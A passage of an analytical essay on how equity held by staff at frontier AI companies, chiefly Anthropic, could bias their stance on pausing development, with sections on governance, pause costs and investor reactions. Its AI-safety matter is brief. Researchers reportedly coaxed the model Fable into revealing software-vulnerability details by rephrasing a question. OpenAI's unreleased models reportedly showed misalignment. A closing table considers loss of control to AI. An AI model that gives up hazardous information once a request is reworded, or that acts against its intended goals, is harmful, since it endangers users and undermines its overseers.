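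The point about tax is weak. Another participant had spent much of that year on tax planning in order to donate more, so the effort a person puts into tax planning is a poor guide to how selfish they are. Someone might also neglect a tax saving that takes weeks of paperwork and still be a little too quick to accept a reassuring test result, which takes no work.

Thomas's main claim is that people's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does. He thinks that choosing whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, for example, easily matters ten times as much. This is a judgement from experience, and he allows that other people may differ from him.

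One reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so never having thought about the stock is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously, and said it was why he had given other reasons too. He listed sources of bias that he recognises in himself, including his friends, his secure and prestigious job, his reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being an insider. He was confident that his stock made only a tiny difference compared with these, though he told the reader, "You're well within your rights to not believe me."

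Thomas's account is better evidence against deliberate self-interest than against unconscious bias. An employee who knew a model was dangerous and opposed a pause to protect their money would probably be aware of their motive. But an employee whose stock had biased them without their noticing could sincerely give the same account as Thomas. Experiments are a better guide to this kind of bias than introspection.

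Another participant wondered whether someone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job in the first place. The reply was that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake, and that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". On this view, good character is most reliable when the danger is obvious, but safety tests often leave the danger unclear.

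### Financial and social bias compared

Thomas claimed that social ties matter ten times as much as stock, and called equity an odd place to intervene when there were easier gains elsewhere. Another reader accepted that social ties might matter more, but concluded that staff should both turn down the equity and make an explicit plan for dealing with their friends' influence. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how hard each bias is to remove as well as how large it is. Even if Thomas is right about size, the bias from stock may be easier to remove, because a company can pay engineers in cash instead but can't replace their friends.

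Medical researchers have a similar dispute over whether convictions should be treated like payments. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think this is a mistake. They describe a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco, in which a Scottish judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Their tests for a conflict of interest are whether a person can in principle get rid of it, whether it biases people in a consistent direction, and whether its influence can spread well beyond one individual. Convictions fail the first two tests, because a scientist can sell shares but can't discard their training, and scientists' convictions bias them in different directions.

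Stock at a frontier AI company meets all three tests. The company could replace it with cash, all holders gain when its price rises, and the company gives it to thousands of people. Individual beliefs about AI meet them less well, since some make staff keener on a pause and others less so. Social ties at work can also favour caution. Thomas describes Anthropic as "peppered with" the kind of people who have quit OpenAI in protest, and a worried employee may find it easier to speak up among such colleagues.

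A company's culture is harder to classify. If most of an engineer's colleagues think their company must stay at the frontier, the social pressure is as consistent and widespread as the financial pressure from stock. The clearest remaining difference is that the company could remove the stock more easily than it could change its culture.

Most papers on the subject draw a less sharp line than Bero and Grundy do. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 papers and found that 96 percent treated non-financial interests as real conflicts. Only six papers warned that disclosing them could distract from financial conflicts. Nearly half of the 206 were editorials, letters or other commentary, so the count reflects opinion in the field and doesn't measure which bias is larger. *Understanding “interests”*,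 another paper on medicine and biomedical science, notes that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts less than those of financial ones. Thomas's estimate that social surroundings matter ten times as much may be right, but these papers contain no figure to check it against.

Treating beliefs as conflicts of interest is also risky. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of American drug advisory committees that had excluded experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured the industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a drug. An AI company that kept people with strong views about AI risk out of safety decisions could similarly lose its most worried evaluators. Bero and Grundy would instead include people with opposing views and recuse those with a financial stake.

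Sometimes the financial and social ties involve the same person. In an exchange in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who had left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for a policy think tank, about the Anthropic equity held by his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most from an AI pause. Karnofsky answered that selling was his wife's decision, that the stock carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, "equity or no". A sale probably would not have made him look impartial, but it would have removed his financial reason to be partial.

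### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith accepted much of Scholl's criticism and took the stock anyway. He agreed that equity could bias safety evaluations, and that even a clear-sighted holder might prefer something worse for the world. He thought this applied to all staff, especially leaders, who have the most stock and the most influence. He wrote that refusing equity would remove much of the problem and let outsiders see that he did not have this conflict.

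But he pointed out that people can have similar biases without equity, because they may not want to risk a cash salary by annoying colleagues. Salary and stock can create different incentives, though, because a salary gives staff a reason to go along with whatever their employer wants. If the leaders of Lena's company decided to pause and promised to keep everyone on, her $300,000 salary would give her a reason to support them, while her $5.76 million in stock would give her a reason to object.

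The amount of money was also too large for Carlsmith to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, and he guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity, depending on how much they gave and to whom. He acknowledged that he also wanted some of the benefits for himself: security, freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and help with supporting his family and perhaps raising children.

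Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule to encourage. Companies could pay all staff in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with everyone else's. If companies changed nothing and safety staff came under pressure to refuse stock, safety work would pay far less than work on making models more capable. He worried that this would drive away strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

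He planned to accept the equity and the conflict for now, talk to colleagues and friends, and reconsider as he learned more or as his role and influence changed. He would give up the stock if he later decided he should. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or withstand a fall in its stock. None of his equity had vested yet, but he noted that the prospect of receiving it already gave him a conflict.

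But the decision can become more expensive while the person thinks about it. An Anthropic employee who put it off in February 2026 would by November have had to give up more than three times as much money on the same shares. Any bias could also affect the review, and many of the colleagues who might advise on it own the same stock.

A researcher at Google DeepMind faced a similar choice, according to *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*. He first thought of declining the equity, then realised how much of his pay it made up. He considered keeping it and roughly offsetting his exposure with other investments, so that the chance of profiting from risky decisions would not muddle his thinking.

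### Belief in the mission

Staff might oppose a unilateral pause even if they owned no stock. An engineer might believe that someone will soon build much more capable AI, that her company is more careful than its rivals, and that it can make the technology safer only while it stays near the front. She would then have a reason to oppose pausing alone, because she would expect less careful companies to take the lead.

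Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without action by regulators.

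Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion before he started at Anthropic. He thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with current knowledge. He supported efforts to stop everyone from building it until they knew how to do so safely, but he did not think Anthropic should shut down by itself, because some rivals seemed determined to race ahead whatever others did. He had already accepted the job and expected equity, so he had a financial interest, though a much smaller one than long-serving staff had.

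Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic by then, took a related view in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Speaking for himself and not the company, he said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. He thought a pause might be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to regulate or rivals to stop, but that the rest of the industry might instead laugh and carry on.

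This reasoning can justify continuing for a very long time. The company stays at the frontier so that it can act well at a critical moment, but by then it may have more to lose from a pause than ever. Carlsmith recognised the problem. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would do so despite its "commercial and institutional momentum". He was also wary of justifying work at Anthropic by the good things it might do when those things would badly damage its business.

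### Why the effect of stock is hard to observe

Outsiders can't easily tell an employee who fears careless rivals from one who is protecting their stock, and many employees probably have both motives. Employees who lost their stock might still oppose a unilateral pause, but that wouldn't prove the stock had no influence. It might already have made them more willing to accept the argument about rivals, or less likely to look for its flaws. Belief in the mission could therefore explain staff opposition on its own, or money could produce the opposition by strengthening that belief.

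Stock could also change decisions only in close cases. Suppose Lena would support a pause without stock if she thought the next model had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and her stock raises that threshold to 12 percent. Her stock changes her decision only if her estimate is at least 10 percent but below 12. At 3 percent she would oppose a pause with or without stock, and at 40 percent she would support one. Someone could watch her through twenty safety disputes without seeing her stock make a difference, even though it could decide a later one.

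The same difficulty arises with whole companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold, because doing so might force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Staff stock could strengthen that incentive, but the prospect of losing revenue would create it even at a company that paid everyone in cash.

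A simple survey of staff would not separate the effects of stock, belief and social ties. Early employees tend to have the most stock, but they have also spent the longest with their colleagues and may have joined because they believed most strongly in the mission. Comparing engineers hired a few months apart at very different share prices would avoid much of this problem. It would still miss any effect that stock has through the company's culture, because the engineers would work among the same wealthy shareholders. A researcher would have to compare whole companies to detect that effect, but Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind differ in much besides how they pay their staff.

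## The view that stock can help safety-minded staff back a pause

Stock might also make staff more useful to people who want a pause, and there are four arguments for this. A warning is easier to believe when it costs the speaker money. Employees who have sold stock can afford to resign or speak out. Staff at Anthropic hold votes that could matter in a dispute over a pause. And if worried people turn down jobs that pay in stock, less worried people may fill them.

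### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Suppose Lena runs the safety tests on her company's next model and concludes that the company must pause. If the stock then falls by 30 percent, she loses about $1.73 million. Her colleagues know this, so they have less reason to suspect her of exaggerating. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that carries information because someone who didn't believe the message would be unlikely to accept the loss.

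One reader of Scholl's 2024 post called this the strongest objection they knew of to his proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash. The reader added that colleagues may see evaluators who are paid the same way they are as part of the group, and so accept expensive decisions from them more readily. Unlike an evaluator with no stock, Lena can tell the other engineers that a pause will hurt her as much as it hurts them.

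But people will give a warning less often if it costs them money. The first two rows of this table are invented for illustration, and the other two follow from them by Bayes' rule, assuming 10 percent of new models are dangerous.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with stock |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm if the model is dangerous | 90% | 60% |
| Raises the alarm if the model is safe | 30% | 5% |
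| Chance of danger after an alarm | 25% | 57% |
| Chance of danger after no alarm | 1.6% | 4.5% |

Out of 100 models, the evaluator with stock correctly flags 6 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 safe ones, so about 57 percent of their alarms are right. Which evaluator is better depends on how likely danger must be before the company's leaders will pause. If they would pause at a 20 percent chance, they would act on either evaluator's alarm, and the one paid in cash would catch more dangerous models but cause more needless pauses. If they would pause only above 50 percent, they would ignore the evaluator paid in cash and catch none of the dangerous models. On these numbers, stock improves safety at a company that is reluctant to act on warnings and reduces it at one that already acts on them.

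Scholl replied that a company of the reluctant kind has a broken process. Scholl thought an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should respond, ideally in ways it has fixed in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning costs them. The reader agreed, but didn't expect real companies to work like that. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause somewhat supports this pessimism, since the pledge was a response fixed in advance. Even so, the reader thought on balance that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

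The signal is weaker outside the company because the public can't easily tell which statements would hurt the stock. Outsiders may therefore trust someone with no stake more, as Jacob Coxon seems to have expected when he resigned. Anthropic likewise tried "to insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in the company when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Drake Thomas doubted that his equity affected him much, but he had still considered committing all of it to charity, mainly so that one employee would be visibly free of financial bias if a crisis came.

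Stock also adds credibility only to warnings, which put the stockholder's own money at risk. A stockholder's judgment that a model is safe protects that money, so it is less convincing than the same judgment from someone paid in cash. This matters a great deal to the public, because a company that releases a model is in effect telling people that it is safe enough.

### Money to resign or speak out

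Some people lack the savings to go without pay, a problem acknowledged in the proposal for a researchers' pledge to stop work. Selling stock can solve it. Lena has sold $1.14 million of stock, in her tender and on the first day of trading. If she pays 40 percent in tax, she has $684,000 left, enough to live on $120,000 a year for more than five years. She could resign over an unsafe release, criticise the company in public, or work unpaid for a group that campaigns for a pause. If she stays, she can argue for a pause without worrying much about losing her job.

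The rest of her stock gives her much less freedom. She would forfeit her unvested units if she resigned, so they give her a reason to stay and avoid trouble until they vest. She would keep her vested shares, but she can't use them to pay rent during the lockup, and a pause could cut their value before she can sell.

Cash pay would have given Lena independence sooner. A colleague who took the same $600,000 a year in cash would have received $2.1 million before tax over three and a half years, nearly twice what Lena has raised by selling stock. Lena is far richer on paper, and if the price holds until she can sell, she will have much more freedom than her colleague. Stock gives an employee more independence than cash only if the price has risen and the employee has been able to sell.

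Because of the lockup, the people at Anthropic who could act independently in a dispute over a pause this winter would mostly be those who sold stock in the earlier tenders. More of OpenAI's staff may be in this position, since current and former employees sold about $13.6 billion of stock in the tenders of October 2025 and August 2026.

Savings can't replace an employer who sponsors a work visa, though. They also free people to act on whatever they believe, so an engineer could afford to resign over a pause as well as over a dangerous model.

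### Votes at Anthropic

Stock usually carries votes, and Anthropic has divided them in an unusual way. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
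| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Ordinary shares give staff little power. If staff came to own a quarter of the Class A shares, they would have about 12 percent of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote everyone else combined.

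The founders vote their single Class F share as a group. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so a dispute among the founders could let investors decide. Seven founders can fail to reach a majority on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but six could split three to three. New share issues can't dilute Class F. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

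Founders can keep this power with very little money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. So voting rights, which Karnofsky mentioned when Scholl asked him about his wife's equity, no longer give founders much reason to keep a large holding.

The trust's power comes mainly from choosing directors. Its trustees pick their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, states that the trust can stop company decisions. These can't be routine decisions, because *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

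Anthropic's staff hold Class E stock. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic limits this stock to votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI, a small newsletter, summarises as "specified protections". The founders and the trust can together elect every director, so Class E carries no vote on who sits on the board. These descriptions suggest that Class E votes cover changes to the company's governance rules, not decisions about particular models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, found that such changes need substantial agreement from several parties.

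According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus lets staff and the founders together overrule the trust. This seems to be a new role for staff. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a power of termination, or "kill switch", held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the company's charter at the time gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent. loops, a pseudonymous author, presumed that any such power lay in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

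If Mowshowitz is right, employees' votes matter most when the founders and the trust disagree. If the directors chosen by the trust ordered a pause and the founders objected, the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust. Staff could give that support to protect their stock, or withhold it if they wanted the pause to continue. The founders might instead be the ones to pause, and the trust's directors might try to replace the chief executive with someone who would resume training. Staff could then join the founders to defend the pause.

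Financial interests make it more likely that the trust would order a pause the founders oppose than that the founders would want a pause the trust opposes, because the trustees have no financial interest in the company and the founders have about $20 billion each. Beliefs could produce the opposite dispute, since some of the founders may well be more worried about AI than the trustees are. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

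This arrangement doesn't let staff start a pause by themselves. It also isn't clear who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such questions. At OpenAI, a safety committee within the nonprofit can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Staff may have more influence by threatening to leave than through any formal vote. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned four days later, after staff had threatened to leave and investors had applied pressure.

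Class E also has no economic value, so Anthropic could give it to an employee paid entirely in cash. The argument for giving staff a voice therefore supports giving them votes, but doesn't require paying them in stock. Employees who held votes without stock would have no financial stake in how they voted.

### Who takes the jobs

A worried engineer who turns down a job because it comes with stock may leave it to someone who cares more about money. Suppose ten dangerous models come up during the career of an engineer named Lena. She would call for a pause over eight of them if she had no stock and over six if she did. The person who would otherwise have her job would call for a pause over only three. Taking the job with its stock therefore leads to three more calls for a pause than turning it down.

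But by the same numbers, she would do even better to take the job and refuse the stock. The argument justifies accepting equity only if refusing it would keep her out of the company, because the employer insists on it or because she can't accept the lower pay. Refusing would have meant giving up a total of $6.9 million, counting the stock Lena had sold by the time of the listing and what she still held.

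The effect on recruitment also depends on whether the company withdraws the stock or an individual avoids it. When one worried applicant turns down a job, the job still comes with equity and attracts people who want to get rich. If the company stopped offering equity for safety jobs and didn't replace it with cash, those people would look elsewhere, and the remaining applicants would, on average, care less about money than the current ones do. There would also be fewer of them, as Carlsmith feared.

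Financial independence can undo some of the benefit of having people inside a company who worry about AI. If an employee who can afford to resign in protest after selling stock does so, they give up their influence over colleagues and presumably the vote attached to their Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees. Their replacement may be just as worried, but will probably start with a large grant of unvested stock and little money from past sales.

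## How much a pause would cost an employee who holds stock

The money an employee would lose in a pause depends on how much stock they hold, how far its price falls and whether they stay at the company:

loss = (shares held × price × fractional fall) + (unvested shares forfeited × price after the fall)

The shares held include unvested shares. Only employees who leave forfeit any, and the formula values the forfeited shares at the lower price because it has already counted the loss from the fall in price.

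Owen, a hypothetical engineer at Anthropic, holds 60,000 shares, 12,000 of them unvested. At the listing price of $83 (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), all 60,000 are worth $4.98 million, and each 1% drop from that price would cost him $49,800. The price falls in this table are illustrations, not forecasts, and the losses are before tax.

| Situation | Assumed fall | Loss if he stays | Loss if he resigns |
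|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause, 60,000 shares | 40% | $1.99 million | $2.59 million |
| Coordinated pause, 60,000 shares | 14% | $697,000 | $1.55 million |
| Unilateral pause, after selling 30,000 vested shares | 40% | $996,000 | $1.59 million |
| Coordinated pause, after selling 30,000 vested shares | 14% | $349,000 | $1.21 million |

If Owen stays and has sold nothing, even the coordinated pause costs him more than a year and a half of the top salary Anthropic advertised for staff engineers in August. Selling half his stock at $83 would halve the loss and give him $2.49 million before tax that a pause couldn't reduce. But most of Anthropic's staff can't sell that much before the spring, and by then the price may be quite different.

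The formula also works for stock options as long as the share price stays above the exercise price, because each option then loses as many dollars as a share does.

### What determines the fall in price

The two assumed falls come from a simple calculation. It assumes that four fifths of the share price rests on profits from AI models the company hasn't built yet, that investors discount future profits at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that the pause lasts two years. If every company stops, those profits arrive two years late but are otherwise unchanged, so they are worth 1/1.1², or 83 percent, of their previous value. Four fifths of the share price therefore loses 17 percent, and the stock falls by 14 percent.

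If the company stops alone, its rivals keep improving their models and win some of its future customers for good. If they take 40 percent of its profits from future models, the remaining profits are worth 0.83 × 0.6, or about half, of their original value, and the stock falls by 40 percent.

Four fifths is a guess, but investors are clearly paying for a much larger business than Anthropic has now. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, the $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times a year's revenue and 200 times a year's adjusted operating profit. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, cites a calculation by the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic's price was justified only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the current rate. Some of that growth could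 come from businesses that have yet to adopt the existing models, so the essay goes a little too far when it calls a pause "a hole in the thesis" behind the valuation. The share price doesn't show how much of the expected growth depends on new models.

A company that pauses alone could lose customers quickly. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Many of them can switch to a better model without waiting for a subscription to expire. The third quarter was a mild example. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions a claim that demand is seasonally weak in those months,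 so model quality may not explain all of the slowdown. Anthropic was still releasing new models throughout the quarter, and a company that released none for two years would fall much further behind its competitors.

A coordinated pause would remove most of the danger of losing customers to rivals, because none of them could release a more capable model. It could even raise profits for a while, since no company would need to spend heavily on training just to keep up. These benefits depend on who takes part. If the American companies stopped and the Chinese ones didn't, the American companies could still lose customers to the Chinese ones.

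Computing contracts limit how much a paused company can save. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $630 billion (Tully) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz). Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, force it to repay debts early and cut off its access to computers.

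Anthropic isn't close to that point. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Kedrosky notes that it earned more in interest over six months than it lost on operations. The listing and the private sale alongside it raised about $118 billion more. Together these sums would cover more than half of the contracts that Tully describes as non-cancellable, and Anthropic would still use much of the capacity to serve existing customers. Idle computers would therefore cost shareholders money during a short pause but wouldn't threaten the company. A long unilateral pause is more dangerous because revenue could shrink while the payments continued.

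Investors also have to guess how long a pause will last. This is easier if the company promises to resume after six months than if it promises to resume when it can show its next model is safe. Without a date, some investors would assume a very long pause.

### Prudence or bad news

A pause could reassure some investors and alarm others. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply reduce the share price, according to Eastmoney's *纽约主计长因安全问题敦促Anthropic暂缓IPO计划* (2026). An investor with these worries might accept a moderate loss from a pause to avoid a much larger one. Insurance might not help. *Anthropic’s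 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the prospectus's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Other investors may want growth above all. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that some could mark the stock down just because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A pause would confirm their fear that the company will put other goals ahead of growth. It would also reveal that the company had found something alarming in its own models, which might lead investors to expect lawsuits or new regulation. Rivals could suffer too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted that bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect how investors saw the other company, and an alarming test result could well have the same effect.

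How far the share price falls on the day a pause is announced also depends on how likely investors thought a pause was. Suppose the company would be worth 100 without a pause and 60 with one, and investors think there is a 20 percent chance of a pause. The price is then already discounted to 92, so it falls by 35 percent when the pause is announced. If investors put the chance at 2 percent, the price falls by almost the full 40 percent. The lower figure may be closer to what they believe. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the odds on a prediction market that Anthropic would ever pause under its safety policy fell from roughly a third when the policy was new to about 2 percent in June 2026. Bettors may not be typical shareholders, but Anthropic has given shareholders little reason to expect a unilateral pause either.

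### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mills reports that it also acknowledged a possible conflict with safety, since its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" corresponding safety measures. A company in that position could slow its capabilities work until the safety measures caught up, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will do this only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, shareholders may be less prepared for a pause than they should be.

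Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, three days after it confidentially submitted the first draft of its prospectus. Its report *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. But according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made training more powerful models conditional on safeguards, and acknowledged that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

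*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic loosened the policy in steps and was worth more at each step. This is weak evidence that money drove the changes, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion over the period. Almost any later change, including a tightening of the policy, would have come at a higher valuation.

The policy change still affects what a pause would cost staff. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could have told investors that a halt was part of a plan they knew about when they invested. A unilateral pause today would contradict what it has told them, so it would probably surprise them more, though a coordinated pause would fit its stated position.

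### OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work and slowed the release of its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its preparedness framework, its policy for severe dangers. Chief executive Sam Altman also said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Anthropic didn't join the pause. It had said a few days earlier that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

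This was therefore a partial, unilateral pause. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its August tender. At first sight, the pause did not harm OpenAI's staff financially.

But investors had agreed on the $852 billion price in March. The increase therefore covers about eight months, five of them before the pause, and most of it could have come before August. OpenAI's business also improved. Deutscher reports that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by the end of the third quarter, 77 percent more than a year earlier, and that growth had picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also credited its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, a productivity application. The price might have risen further without the pause.

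The pause was also too mild to test the larger losses in Owen's table. OpenAI released Astra at the start of September, so investors in November saw a company with a strong new model on sale. The episode does show that a brief, partial pause needn't ruin a company's next funding round.

The pause may even have helped OpenAI keep researchers, a benefit that Owen's table leaves out. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of them would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, a pause can help a company keep people whose departure would hurt its stock, at least when its staff are worried enough.

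### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, three days after releasing Fable 5. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) writes that media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could find the same information.

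The analysts Roytburg interviewed expected some damage. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud computing industry, thought Anthropic and the government would soon make up and then clash again within weeks. He worried that foreign customers might switch to AI from their own countries, and said that fighting the government hurt Anthropic's future valuation and stock price. Anthropic had no public share price yet to check these opinions against. Investors had paid about $57 a share in May and paid $83 at the listing in November, about 46 percent more, but they had many other things to consider, including Anthropic's rapid growth and the market for AI companies.

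The suspension also differed from a development pause because it stopped Anthropic from selling two finished models and wasn't aimed at the training of new ones. A company that pauses development keeps its current revenue but gives up future products. The suspension could therefore have cost more than a pause would in the first weeks, but much less over two years. The government also imposed the suspension without warning, so investors had to consider that officials might do it again. If a company chose a pause and explained it in advance, investors would have less reason for that fear, but more reason to wonder whether its managers wanted growth at all.

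Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers could more easily estimate the effect of a future pause by comparing the stock's movement after the announcement with the movements of Alphabet, Meta and the wider market. If Anthropic paused alone, its stock should fall relative to the others. In a coordinated pause, all the AI companies should lose value, and Anthropic probably the most, because it has no other business. Only a large effect would stand out from the stock's other movements. Anthropic's stock fell about 16 percent between its first close on 19 November and 24 November without any pause, more than the 14 percent loss from a coordinated pause in Owen's table.

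### Which kind of pause staff would prefer

Stock gives staff a reason to prefer a coordinated pause to a unilateral one of the same length. On the figures in the table, Owen would be $1.29 million better off with coordination. That amount depends entirely on the assumption that rivals would take 40 percent of the company's future profits, but he would be better off with coordination if they took any share of those profits.

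The comparison can change if the pauses differ in length. Suppose Anthropic stopped alone for six months and lost only 5 percent of its profits from future models to rivals. In the same simple model, the stock would fall by about 7.5 percent and Owen would lose roughly $375,000, just over half what a two-year coordinated pause would cost him. Governments that had spent years negotiating a halt might also be slow to lift it. An employee thinking only of money could reasonably choose a short unilateral pause over a long international one.

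The cost also depends on what else the employee owns. An Anthropic employee with OpenAI stock from a previous job might gain on that stock if Anthropic paused alone, because OpenAI could win Anthropic's customers. In a coordinated pause, both stocks would probably fall.

For most staff, though, not pausing costs the least, unless they think a pause would prevent something worse for the stock. Their shares give them a reason to prefer a coordinated pause to a unilateral one, but no reason to work for either. It can also cost them very little to say that the company should pause only if its rivals do. If Owen thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the rivals will agree, that position has an expected cost to him of about $35,000, compared with nearly $2 million if the company pauses alone. Public support for coordination, such as the staff letter of July 2026, is therefore weak evidence that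 someone wants a pause. Using time and influence to make rivals more likely to agree is stronger evidence.

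## Whether the stock pays if advanced AI goes badly

The losses in Owen's table are based on the assumption that his stock would keep its value if Anthropic didn't pause, but it might not. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus's risk section is about 69,800 words long, according to Mills, more than four times the length of Meta's. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

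A catastrophe could make employees' stock worthless, which gives them a financial reason to want to prevent one. But the stock pays them only if things go well, so they may also give too little weight to the chance that things go badly. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of disaster and on what each employee values besides money.

### What a share is worth in each outcome

| Outcome | What a share is worth | What money can buy |
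|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of control, with survivors | Nothing, unless the AI systems respect human property | Whatever survivors still trade with one another |
| Nationalisation | What the government pays for it | Much the same as today |
| Mass unemployment with rich shareholders | Possibly far more than today | More than today, and it replaces lost wages |
| Market crash | A fraction of its former price | Much the same as today |

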